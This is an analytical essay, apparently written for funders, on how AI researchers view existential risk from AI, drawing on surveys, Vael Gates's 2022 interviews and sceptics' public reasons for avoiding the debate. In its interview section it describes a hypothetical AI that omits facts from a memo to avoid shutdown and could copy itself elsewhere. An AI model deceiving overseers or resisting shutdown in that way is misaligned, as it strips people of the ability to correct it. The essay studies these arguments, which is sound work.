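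The wording of a question affects how AI researchers answer it. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could do the same for every occupation. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. An occupation is mostly a collection of tasks, so it is hard to see why the answers should be 69 years apart.

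*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) cites Karger's experiment as proof that wording can badly distort a survey. One of the panel's researchers replied that eliciting very low probabilities is a special problem and that the institute was testing the effects of wording in its panel. Until someone publishes such a test for questions about extinction, a funder should treat 5% as a sign that many researchers will not dismiss AI risk, not as an estimate of the risk.

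### Doubts about scaling, and what has happened since

Like Field's respondents, most people in a survey accompanying a panel report on the future of AI research doubted that existing methods could produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the report in March 2025 (AAAI 2025), after panel work that began in summer 2024 and ended in spring 2025, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Of the 475 people surveyed, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, a forum post about the report, 67% of respondents were academics and 19% worked for companies.

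A researcher who doubts scaling could still worry about AI risk, either because they expect AGI to come from a new method or because they worry about systems that fall short of it. But someone who thinks AGI will come eventually, but needs ideas nobody has had yet, can reasonably rank extinction below misinformation. This view would fit both the AAAI result and the London finding that half of respondents thought AGI inevitable, though the two surveys had different samples.

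All these surveys predate the AI systems of 2026. AI agents now often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In October 2023, respondents to AI Impacts' survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics, but AI has already solved several such problems. Researchers can still disagree about whether this progress came from scaling or from new methods, and whether it will lead to AGI. But those who ignored AI risk because they expected slow progress now have much less reason to ignore it.

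Support among researchers for slowing AI may have grown since 2023. In AI Impacts' survey that year, 35% of respondents said that slower AI progress than the current rate would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the survey that Sandle described in 2026, more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The questions and samples differ, so the change may be smaller than it looks, but a funder should not assume that a researcher who was unconcerned in 2023 or 2024 still is.

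## Interviews with researchers who had not been asked before

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. The researchers could argue back, which a survey does not allow, and the interviews are the closest thing to a systematic version of Open Philanthropy's 25 conversations. Outsiders can check much of what was said because 83 of the researchers agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Field later took survey statements from the objections in those transcripts. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT's release, when Gates's main example of an impressive system was GPT-3.

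### An invitation that left out AI safety

According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates chose 92 of the researchers at random from submissions to the 2021 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The other five came from outside recommendations. In a forum discussion of the project, Gates recalled that the cold email offered payment and described a study of how AI researchers "perceive AI and the future of the field". The email mentioned AI's benefits and risks but not AI safety. Gates remembered the response rate as usually under 5%.

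At that rate, 92 interviews would have taken more than 1,800 invitations, whereas most of Open Philanthropy's requests led to a conversation. But the email, like AI Impacts' survey invitation, did not reveal a focus on AI risk, so a funder cannot infer from the low response rate whether researchers refuse on principle to discuss AI risk.

Gates thought the people who replied were disproportionately friendly and sociable, had time to spare, and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn money. They were also fairly junior. The 97 included 38 doctoral students and about 15 professors of any rank. The people Open Philanthropy met were mostly more established, so Gates came closer to a cross-section of the field but met fewer of the senior people whose objections a funder might most want to hear.

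The five recommended researchers were generally more senior. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes them as people whose opinions about safety seemed particularly useful. Gates offered more money for these interviews and doubted that the five would have agreed without it.

### Three steps of the argument

The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place on Zoom. Gates (2022) explained in a seminar at Stanford that the interviews began with general questions about AI's benefits and risks and about the world in 50 years. Three core questions followed, built around an imaginary AI chief executive.

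Gates first asked whether anyone would ever build an AI system that could do such a job, and when. Gates then asked the researcher to imagine telling the system to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money. The second question was whether highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and whether this was dangerous.

For the third question, Gates described a system that needs human approval for its plans and has to summarise them in a one-page memo. The system notices that people shut it down when the memo includes certain facts, so it leaves those facts out. Nobody has given it a desire to survive, so this is a case of instrumental convergence. Gates asked what the researcher thought of the argument that highly intelligent systems would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down, and that this was dangerous.

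The *“AI Risk Discussions” website* reports that Maheen Shermohammed analysed the transcripts after Sam Huang had tagged the answers. The analysis counted a researcher as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point. The last column of the table applies a stricter test and can be calculated from the other three. For example, of the 95 people who answered on the alignment argument, 55 called it valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have done both.

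| Claim | Answered | Accepted at some point | Rejected at some point | Accepted and never rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will eventually build very general AI | 94 | 73 | 30 | 64 |
| It will not do exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous | 95 | 55 | 58 | At most 37 |
| It will have an incentive to avoid shutdown, which is dangerous | 91 | 55 | 51 | At most 40 |

By the generous count, 58% accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the shutdown argument. By the strict count, at most 39% and 44% did. The field was divided, and many researchers were ambivalent. Some probably changed their minds during the conversation, while others may have accepted one part of an argument and rejected another.

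Accepting both arguments is also a much weaker position than believing in AI risk, because neither includes extinction or a permanent loss of control. Even so, only 44% of the academics who answered both questions accepted both, and the share was slightly lower in industry.

About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Once someone described the problem, roughly 53% of those who had never heard of alignment accepted the argument for it, compared with about 64% of those who had. Like Field's weak correlations, this modest difference makes it hard to blame most scepticism on unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary.

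### The commonest objections

Many who doubted the alignment argument expected researchers to solve the problem in the normal course of making AI work. Others thought that developers would test systems before release or choose better objectives, or that perfect alignment was unnecessary. Some pointed out that people have alignment problems too, and that humanity has survived them.

The two most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers would not choose an objective that gave a system an incentive to avoid being shut down, and that people or other AI systems would supervise it. Seventeen researchers considered misuse a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought humanity faced worse large-scale dangers. Gates noted that Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, which may have put nuclear war on people's minds.

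Gates had answers to many of these points. Some researchers said that people could physically stop a dangerous system, and Gates replied that a system as clever as a person might foresee this and copy itself elsewhere. To the objection that humans are misaligned too, Gates answered that most humans have little power and that they share a biology and much of their outlook. Gates was more sympathetic to the objection that nobody can predict how a system will fail until it is nearly built, and agreed that it would make sense to wait if advanced AI were 300 years away.

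The researchers' objections seem more like sensible first responses, improvised in the interview, than expert rebuttals they had kept to themselves. Several researchers gave similar objections independently, as the hidden-counterargument hypothesis predicts, but the interview itself may have produced some of the similarity, because anyone who hears about a machine told to maximise profit is likely to think of giving it a better goal. The objections were also mostly familiar from the literature, and Gates found that most researchers in the main sample had given little thought to the world 50 years ahead.

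The view that ordinary research will solve alignment is still a serious one, and Dewey had met it among researchers years earlier. Gates called it a "point of confusion" and doubted that companies had strong enough incentives to align their systems perfectly. To make progress, the two sides would have to discuss which failures companies have a commercial reason to fix, but an interview with several other questions leaves little time for that.

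### Three conversations

The researcher in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) is a computational neuroscientist who worried about surveillance and automated weapons. They thought climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was more likely than AI to make society collapse. They expected general AI to be more than 50 years away, partly because growth that looks exponential at first often levels off.

One researcher agreed with the alignment argument at once, but for a largely political reason. They thought a society or a company could never agree on what the system's objective should be. Gates replied that aligning a system with even one person might be hard. The researcher agreed with that too, and added that nobody understood how such systems worked.

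The researcher objected to the story about the memo. They said everything depended on the objective, and that it seemed "pretty ridiculous" to tell a robot chief executive to maximise profit rather than people's happiness. They then conceded that simple objectives can have terrible effects in complex systems, and said they certainly wouldn't build one like this.

The usual reply is that a system told to maximise happiness also cannot do so once it is switched off, so a kinder objective does not remove the incentive to avoid being switched off. Instead of making this reply, Gates asked whether the researcher had heard of AI safety (they had) or AI alignment (they had not), and explained why some people see an existential risk. Gates later praised the researcher as "ahead of the game" for wanting a system that pursued human values. This kept the conversation friendly but left the objection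 untested.

At the end, Gates asked what would lead the researcher to work on long-term risks. They said they would have to believe that AI was heading towards an existential risk within the next few years, though they would not need much convincing. Their own field did not seem to contribute to the problem, and they had other priorities, so it was "something to get to eventually". They had not changed their mind about anything. The researcher accepted much of the argument but thought there was plenty of time. A funder who had received no reply from them might have wrongly assumed that they had a strong objection they were not sharing.

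A second researcher, labeled 7ujun in the transcripts, had a more technical objection, which readers quoted in the forum discussion. GPT-3 had learned from text by a huge number of people, and 7ujun thought it behaved like a mixture of their personalities. Even if one of these personalities wanted to kill everyone, the others might stop it from making and carrying out a plan. Gates suggested that developers could train a model on one person's writing if there were enough of it. The researcher answered that this would take an enormous amount of text, and asked whether Gates had any idea how much.

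This is closer to what the hidden-counterargument hypothesis predicts, because the researcher identified a specific weakness in the argument that language models could lead to dangerous agents. After the transcript was published, one reader replied that incoherence also makes a system less capable, so developers would remove it for commercial reasons. Another thought that a suitable prompt could already keep GPT-3 in one character, and wished Gates had asked about some experiments the researcher had mentioned. Today's AI agents suggest that the first reader was largely right, but the objection deserved a longer discussion in 2022 than it got.

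David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, already knew the arguments and agreed to be named when Gates published their conversation. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), he described himself as a "hanger-on to the AI safety world". He feared a runaway increase in the power of machines, but also that existing governments could become permanent dictatorships with or without AI, and he wondered why people in AI safety did not discuss this more.

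Duvenaud nevertheless worked on something else. He said his research area was fun, offered satisfying problems within his reach, and did not require engineering on the scale of OpenAI or DeepMind. A funder who looked only at his research topic could easily have mistaken him for someone unconcerned about AI risk. His criticism would also have been useful to a funder, even though he was more worried than most of his colleagues.

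### Five months later

On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask about the effects of the interview, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said it had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to do something new in their work.

These are large effects for a conversation of an hour or less, but the first question did not cover what had changed or in which direction, so the answers cannot show how many people Gates persuaded. A researcher could have answered yes after becoming more worried, becoming less worried, or learning that a field called AI alignment existed. About 60% of those who had not accepted the alignment argument reported a lasting effect, compared with 45% of those who had.

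The reports of new actions are also hard to interpret. None of the 13 researchers who had expressed interest in alignment research later reported doing anything new. The researchers who did report new actions had either said they would not work on alignment or had not answered the question. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates describes looking for traits that would predict which conversations had lasting effects, and calls the analysis "a messy process".

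During the interviews, 24 of 58 researchers (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. Gates usually did not ask about this when people seemed frustrated or very unlikely to have changed their minds. If none of the other 39 researchers had changed their minds, the share would fall to 25%.

### The interviewer's effect on the answers

At the Stanford seminar, Gates described existential risk as their greatest worry about AI and saw "a very good possibility that we'll die early from AGI". Gates was not a neutral interviewer, and many of the interviews were debates in which Gates argued one side. The debates helped draw out reasons a questionnaire would miss, but a researcher who eventually agreed may have been persuaded, or may have grown tired of arguing with a pleasant interviewer who was paying them.

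Gates thought the relationship between interviewer and researcher mattered a great deal and compared the interviews to therapy, where trust affects how open people are to change. A friendly manner, a position at Stanford and some knowledge of AI had probably helped. These advantages make it harder to separate the strength of the argument from the effect of the person presenting it. Gates could have measured the interviewer's effect by randomly assigning researchers to either a worried interviewer or a sceptical one who knew the same arguments.

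The analysis has weaknesses too. One person did most of the tagging, and nobody systematically checked it. Tagging meant reducing long, hesitant answers to "valid" or "invalid", and the neuroscientist's reply about the memo shows how hard that could be. Anyone who doubts the totals can read the published transcripts.

### Optimists who had studied the question

In 2019 and 2020, AI Impacts interviewed people who already knew the arguments well but were relatively optimistic. They included Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, and Robin Hanson, whose doubts about a sudden leap in AI abilities Open Philanthropy had recorded in 2016. AI Impacts could learn which doubts remain after someone has studied the arguments, while Gates could learn how researchers respond when they first hear them.

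Shah's interview became known for his estimate of a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people. A reader asked which dangers the estimate covered, since other definitions of AI risk include many more bad outcomes. Shah replied that nearly everything in the interview concerned systems that work against humans. He added that at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

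Shah added that his number seemed to put him far from the philosopher Will MacAskill, though they agreed on most of the considerations and differed mainly in how they combined them. He expected to agree with MacAskill more than with a random safety researcher who also said 90%. A funder who grouped experts by their probabilities, without discussing their reasons with them, would therefore have put Shah with the wrong people.

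Interviews with informed optimists still leave out the people who dismissed the subject early. They are also weak evidence of how common a view is, because AI Impacts chose the interviewees for their optimism. Another project, *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), is based on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. It began from the observation that many of the field's ideas exist only "in people's heads" and in lunchtime conversations, which fits what one person had told Garfinkel about unwritten arguments for AI risk.

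### Meeting published critics at Mila

In September 2023, a writer who identified with the AI safety community met Blake Richards, Dhanya Sridhar and Guillaume Lajoie, researchers affiliated with Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. That July they had co-written an essay in the magazine Noema criticising open letters that presented the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. The writer wanted to understand why they considered the focus on extinction a distraction from present harms.

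Their position was narrower than a denial of AI risk. They did not oppose research on extinction and thought it should be part of the wider discussion, but they objected to well-respected researchers calling extinction a global priority. To Richards, that phrase implied huge government funding and regulation, as with global warming. He expected politicians to remember only a few points from any meeting about AI, and feared that talk of extinction would crowd out a warning about biased models in mortgage lending.

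Lajoie complained that when he questioned the risk of extinction, people would bring up other serious harms, as if he had denied those too. The three preferred to discuss "rogue AI takeover", which was more specific and made such shifts harder. They were also reluctant to give dates for advanced AI. Richards compared this to guessing the colour of a dinosaur from very little evidence, where polling palaeontologists would produce a precise-looking answer without adding any knowledge.

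The writer then asked whether putting present harms first meant that governments should ignore future climate change and deal only with the damage it is doing now. The researchers said no, because scientists understand how emissions cause warming and agree that cutting emissions would help, while experts disagree about whether pausing AI would make anyone safer. Richards thought AI was where climate science had been in the 1970s. He would make AI safety a priority if the evidence came to resemble the evidence on climate change from around 2000.

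One crux in this exchange, which the funder could investigate, was how strong the evidence must be before governments act. Some of the disagreement was about wording. Richards said he would have supported a statement that researchers need to consider extinction from AI. All three suggested that both camps could ask politicians for audits of AI systems, interpretable AI, and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

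Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026) include "radical confrontation" and "disengagement" among the ways people handle the tension between AI safety and AI ethics. The Mila researchers did neither when someone asked them to explain their views. But they had already published their criticism, so their willingness to talk is weak evidence about critics who have published nothing.

### The sceptics who are still missing

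Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, is a well-informed sceptic who has repeatedly agreed to such conversations. He told the blogger Jeff Kaufman in 2017 that machines would probably match human intelligence one day, but not for a very long time. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) records that he did not think work on long-term AI risk was valuable. In 2022 he spoke to Gates and allowed the transcript to appear under his name. In September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release, he was still arguing that people, not programs, are in charge, according to Amii's *Why AI isn't as scary as you think with Michael Littman* (2025).

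Littman's example shows that a funder can find an experienced sceptic who is willing to talk, and that rapid progress in AI does not necessarily change a sceptic's mind. But few prominent sceptics appear in these interview projects. Gates's random sample was unlikely to include many, and the five recommended researchers had thought unusually closely about alignment but were not necessarily sceptical of it.

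The 2022 interviews are also a poor guide to how common each objection is today. Of the 73 researchers who expected very general AI, only 32% ever gave a date within 50 years. Those who thought it would never arrive most often said they could not see it emerging from the progress being made then. Researchers who wanted to see examples of misalignment in existing systems would now have far more evidence. Objections about testing, oversight and commercial incentives depend less on when people expect very general AI, so they are the most worth asking about again.

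## The reasons sceptics give for staying out

The interview projects reached few prominent sceptics, but several have explained in public why they avoid certain discussions of AI risk. People do not always know or admit why they do things, but their own explanations are better evidence than their opponents' guesses. Their explanations are also easier to act on, because a funder can rewrite a question that a researcher calls loaded but can do little with a rival's claim that the researcher is protecting a salary.

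### Questions that assume the risk

Dietterich's refusal of the AI Impacts survey is unusually informative because he read the questions first and then explained his reasons to Scientific American. Some questions asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that can outperform people at every task, and he said almost any answer to these could support alarming conclusions. He liked some of the other questions, but thought the survey should have analysed particular risks and ways to reduce them instead of focusing on how much people should worry.

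Assuming that such a machine will be built can greatly change a researcher's answer. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that anyone will ever build one, and a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if they did. The researcher's overall estimate for this route to extinction is 1%, but they would answer 10% to a question that assumes the machine exists.

This does not explain the survey's main result, because AI Impacts also asked about extinction from future AI advances in general, without that assumption, and the median answer was still 5%. Dietterich's broader complaint still applies, since a respondent who thinks extinction is the wrong thing to ask about can only give a low number or leave the survey.

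He also said he would prefer that someone fund careful research on each risk and benefit. He had discussed AI risk with GiveWell in 2014, so his refusal looks like an objection to a particular questionnaire. A funder could have replied by asking him to design that research.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, makes a more basic objection. She argues that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies, although people use it as if it did. If she is right, nobody can sensibly estimate the chance that "AI" will cause extinction, because the question has no clear subject. A funder could avoid the term and ask about a specific system, such as a program that runs a company's computers without supervision and can copy itself to others. Bender might still think the question a waste of time, but her answer would show whether she objects to the word or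 to the scenario.

### Claims that nobody can test

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the same survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying a mechanism, and that it was vague about what the imagined AI could do and when.

A claim without a mechanism is very hard to refute. If a critic shows that one route to catastrophe is implausible, a defender can suggest another. If nothing has gone wrong by 2040, the defender can say the machines are not yet capable enough. A scientist could reasonably decline to argue on those terms.

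Defenders can reply that researchers can already test parts of the argument. They can check whether training gives a system goals that its designers did not intend, as it did with the agent that learned to collect keys, or whether a system tries to avoid shutdown in order to finish a task. The results can make particular steps in the argument more or less believable, though no such experiment can show that humanity will lose control.

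Sceptics can also say what evidence would worry them. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Mila and Google, describes several "checkpoints" on the way to extinction. AI systems currently depend on people to mine metals, run power stations and build chip factories. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless machines could do all of this, so a fully automated supply chain would be a warning sign.

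Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, doubt that the later checkpoints would help. They argue that a superintelligence could make money on financial markets and manipulate people into giving it what it needs. But they define a superintelligence as something that greatly exceeds humans in almost every domain, including persuasion, which makes this conclusion unsurprising. It is more useful to ask whether clear warning signs would appear before any system became that capable. A sceptic who says the claim is untestable may be quite willing to discuss that question.

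### Debates that lend the claim credit

Some sceptics seem to avoid debating AI risk because sharing a stage can make two positions look equally respectable. Biologists often refuse to debate creationists for the same reason. Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, said before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that existential risk "isn't a productive conversation" for public policy, according to DailyAI. Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute opened a podcast episode recorded on 1 April by announcing that they had "seen the light" and were going all in on AI safety (Hanna and Gebru, 2024). A joke like this lets critics comment on a claim without treating it as worth an answer, though neither of them gave that as their reason for making it.

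The argument that debating AI risk lends it credibility was stronger when few people had heard of the subject. Price and Connelly (2023) observe in *Nature and the Machines* that it had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street by mid-2023. That June, LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell debated Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark in Canada on whether AI research poses an existential threat. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* reports that 67% of the audience already thought it did before the debate. LeCun and Mitchell could not have denied the claim credibility by declining to take part.

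LeCun seems to have thought that sceptics were too quiet. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* reports that he wrote a Facebook post in October 2023 asking experts who did not believe in extinction threats to speak up, then argued with Bengio in the comments. Andrew Ng, another prominent sceptic, had called for "a real conversation" about realistic risks that June in his newsletter piece *Existential Risk?*.

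Clear refusals to debate are harder to document than these critics' reputations might suggest. Pinker turned down a live debate and gave his reasons, but first-hand accounts of LeCun or Gebru turning down a specific debate about AI risk are hard to find. Gebru has publicly discussed the beliefs behind that debate at length, for example at the event transcribed in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. She spoke there with Émile Torres, who also criticises those beliefs, but this does not show that she had refused to debate someone who holds them.

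Bender told Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, that she will not converse with people who "won't posit my humanity as an axiom in the conversation". Weil quotes this rule after describing a lecture at which a man in the audience questioned whether people deserve moral respect because they are human. The rule applies to any conversation, whether about chatbots or grammar, and someone worried about extinction can accept it. It could easily be mistaken for a refusal to debate, but in July 2022 Bender argued on stage with Christopher Manning, a Stanford computer scientist who disagrees with her about whether language models grasp meaning.

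Critics may also avoid debates because they expect to learn nothing. *Munk AI debate*, written by a supporter of Bengio and Tegmark's side, lists five ways the two sides talked past each other, which supports Pinker's preference for writing. A private conversation with a funder avoids most of these problems, since there is no audience to mislead. A researcher may still worry that the funder will later mention the meeting as a sign of expert interest, so the funder should promise in advance not to do this.

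### Attention taken from present harms

Many sceptics say that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI is already causing. A 2023 editorial in Nature argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, attracts investment, and weakens the case for regulating companies. It added that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

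Richards and his co-authors make this argument more carefully. They say that governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can study only so many problems. They add that some policies conflict. Restricting the release of open AI models might help prevent an uncontrollable system, but it could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. They compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, a real danger that societies spend little on because other problems are more pressing.

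In *Nature and the machines*, Price and Connelly answer that the journal failed to consider the consequences of being wrong. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complains more simply that the editorial dismissed the danger "without engagement". That is true of much of the editorial, but arguing that discussion of a danger is distracting is different from arguing that the danger is unreal. AI risk could be both real and distracting, so a sceptic who gives this reason may have no hidden counterargument.

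The evidence that talk of extinction distracts politicians from other AI problems is weak so far. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on problems such as deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that claims of distraction are largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. Their examples also cannot show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

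Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about AI catastrophe distract people from present harms, in a study of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the headlines made people more afraid of catastrophe, but they remained more worried about present problems such as bias and job losses. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. People can worry about both kinds of harm more easily than a legislature can pass laws on both. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that society should discuss both, but that does not settle which should be funded next.

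The worry that AI risk is a distraction is a better reason to refuse to sign an open letter than to refuse to meet a funder. A funder about to spend millions on AI risk is among the people whose attention these critics most want to redirect. The Mila researchers explained their views when someone from the AI safety community asked. A critic who still declines may think the funder has already decided, so the funder should say how much money the conversation could affect.

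### The other side's money and status

According to Swoboda and colleagues, who cite a 2023 news report, Gebru sees warnings about extinction as a diversion by people who also invest heavily in AI companies. An executive who says a product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is powerful. In Schneier on Security's *AI Risks*, Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders add that the rules some technology leaders have requested would be expensive to follow, which would protect large companies from start-ups.

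*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if the industry leaders who signed that year's statement on extinction really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres and handed everything over to governments. On this view, the leaders' warnings serve as advertising, and a critic who debates them contributes to it.

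The test is too strict, because an executive might sincerely fear AI and also think that stopping alone would leave the field to more careless rivals. That belief may be convenient, but it is not obviously insincere. Not everyone who gave such warnings had something to sell, either. Many who signed the statement were academics, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the industry freely.

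Sceptics have interests too. Yampolskiy compares AI researchers who dismiss the danger to tobacco company representatives who assured the public that cigarettes were safe. When LeCun worked at Meta, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that he opposed people who wanted to keep AI systems locked up because the concentration of power through proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than everything else. Meta was releasing its own models openly at the time, so an opponent could say that he was defending his employer. He could have been doing that and also meant what he said, but neither would show whether open models are safe.

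Accusations about status are even harder to check. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* calls some of those who warn of disaster "spotlight-seeking luminaries". Yampolskiy relays the opposite suggestion, that people reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth. A funder can't measure either motive and would do better to check the arguments. But someone who distrusts a funder's motives might talk to a person with no stake in the grant.

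### A shortage of time

Margaret Mitchell ignored the AI Impacts survey because it was unwanted extra work. She also had objections to it that nobody could have guessed from her silence. She suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard, and she criticised the organisers for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

Lack of time is probably the most common reason for not replying and the least informative, because researchers are busy whether or not AI risk is real. But people make time for things they consider important, so someone who says they are too busy may mean that the subject isn't worth an hour. A funder can test this by asking a single question that takes two minutes to answer, and if the researcher replies, the obstacle was time.

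### What a public argument cost Oren Etzioni

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, did what worried funders say they want from sceptics. He published an article in MIT Technology Review arguing that experts did not consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity, and supported it with a survey that asked researchers only when they thought superintelligence would arrive. In response, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and about a quarter said it would never happen. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the researchers saw a threat.

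Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell wrote a harsh reply, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's survey had asked about a threat to humanity and Etzioni's had not. More than half of the highly cited researchers who answered Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him as unworried, although he was one of the researchers best known for worrying about AI.

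They also rejected the idea that discussing dangers means ignoring benefits. Engineers who study how a nuclear power station could melt down are not overlooking the value of cheap electricity.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the survey, because a person can expect something to happen in 40 years and want to prepare for it now. Etzioni did not defend his inference in his response. He said all three agreed that data was needed and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also said time would settle their other differences.

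Etzioni also apologised for quoting in his article an anonymous fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that he should not have included the remark and that Bostrom had accepted his emailed apology.

Etzioni had brought much of this on himself, but other sceptics could still conclude that a short article may draw a long public correction from two professors. The exchange also did little to test the case for AI risk, because most of it was about whom each survey had covered and whether people had been rude. The anonymous fellow was a senior researcher who had strong feelings about Bostrom but would not express them under their own name, and their published remark was an insult with no argument in it. Some silent experts may despise the case for AI risk without having a counterargument.

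### Careers and reputations

Few AI researchers would advance their careers by studying AI risk in order to reject it. A computer scientist who spends six months on a rebuttal is working outside their speciality, on a claim that many colleagues think doesn't deserve a rebuttal. Swoboda and colleagues noted in 2025 that sceptics' arguments were common in the press but that hardly any scholarly work developed them systematically. This could be because sceptics have good arguments but no reward for writing them up, or because their arguments tend to fail when someone tries to develop them.

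Until about 2015, a researcher who took AI risk seriously could look like a crank, as Russell and Karnofsky both described. The ridicule did not stop at once. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, an American technology think tank gave its mock "Luddite award" to a loose group of worriers that included Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Nature published an editorial defending their "legitimate concerns", though it later told people to stop talking about doomsday. Such ridicule mainly silences people who are worried. It can also leave sceptics uninformed, because studying a disreputable idea closely enough to refute it takes time and may look odd to colleagues.

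Researchers also had funding to protect. Yampolskiy reports that a paper on deliberately malevolent AI led some senior researchers to contact its writers, concerned that it would affect their field's funding and development. He does not name them and is hardly a neutral witness, but he describes what they did, not just what he thinks they felt. He also lists "Keep it Quiet" among the objections he has met, made by people who fear that public discussion will lead to regulation or another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest collapse. By 2023 governments were discussing regulation anyway, so its opponents had more to gain by speaking.

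Employees face a more direct risk. A former Google employee told Weil that success in the technology industry depends on "keeping your mouth shut" about anything disturbing. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell lost their jobs leading Google's ethical AI team after a dispute about a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while the company says she left voluntarily, according to Rappler. The paper covered harms such as bias and environmental damage, but an employee who saw what happened might avoid public criticism of any kind. Bender, who co-wrote the paper, kept her university post. When colleagues praised her outspokenness, she asked what else tenure was for. Funders should therefore expect more candour from tenured professors than from company researchers, at least on the record.

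Since 2023, the bigger deterrent has often been the prospect of being labelled. People may be called "doomers" for expressing concern and "deniers" or industry apologists for expressing doubt. A researcher who thinks there is a 2% chance of catastrophe and that current policy proposals are foolish could be called both in the same week, and so has good reasons to say nothing.

Labels are more likely to stick when AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. *Closing the Gap*, by bradleclerc, summarises a study by Roytburg and Miller of co-authorship in the two communities. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of papers accounted for 85% of the links between the two. Without the top 1% of authors who bridge the communities, those links disappeared. Critics may respond better to an invitation from one of these authors than to one from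 a funder they associate with the other side.

### Boundary work

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term "boundary work" for the ways scientists describe science to separate it from what they consider non-science. He argued that they do this partly to gain authority and resources, and to protect their independence. Where they draw the line can therefore depend on what they are trying to defend.

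Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton's warnings by saying it is important to recognise when "sci-fi is dressed up as science". This dismisses the warnings as unscientific without identifying a mistake in them. They also make a separate and better argument, that AI's present harms deserve attention.

People worried about AI risk also limit who counts as an expert. Yampolskiy says that most AI experts are the "wrong experts", because knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert in its safety. He compares them to a cement specialist asked where to put a building's emergency exits. He also dismisses psychologists, web developers and "professional atheists" who comment on the subject. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that letters by industry leaders were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an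 expert". Margaret Mitchell's complaint about the missing ethics conferences was also about who is treated as an expert.

Dietterich's refusal doesn't fit well with the idea that AI researchers stay out to guard their authority. He objected to an assumption in the questions and to the lack of careful analysis, and he wanted someone to fund better research. In 2014 he had doubted that AI researchers were the right people to assess safety.

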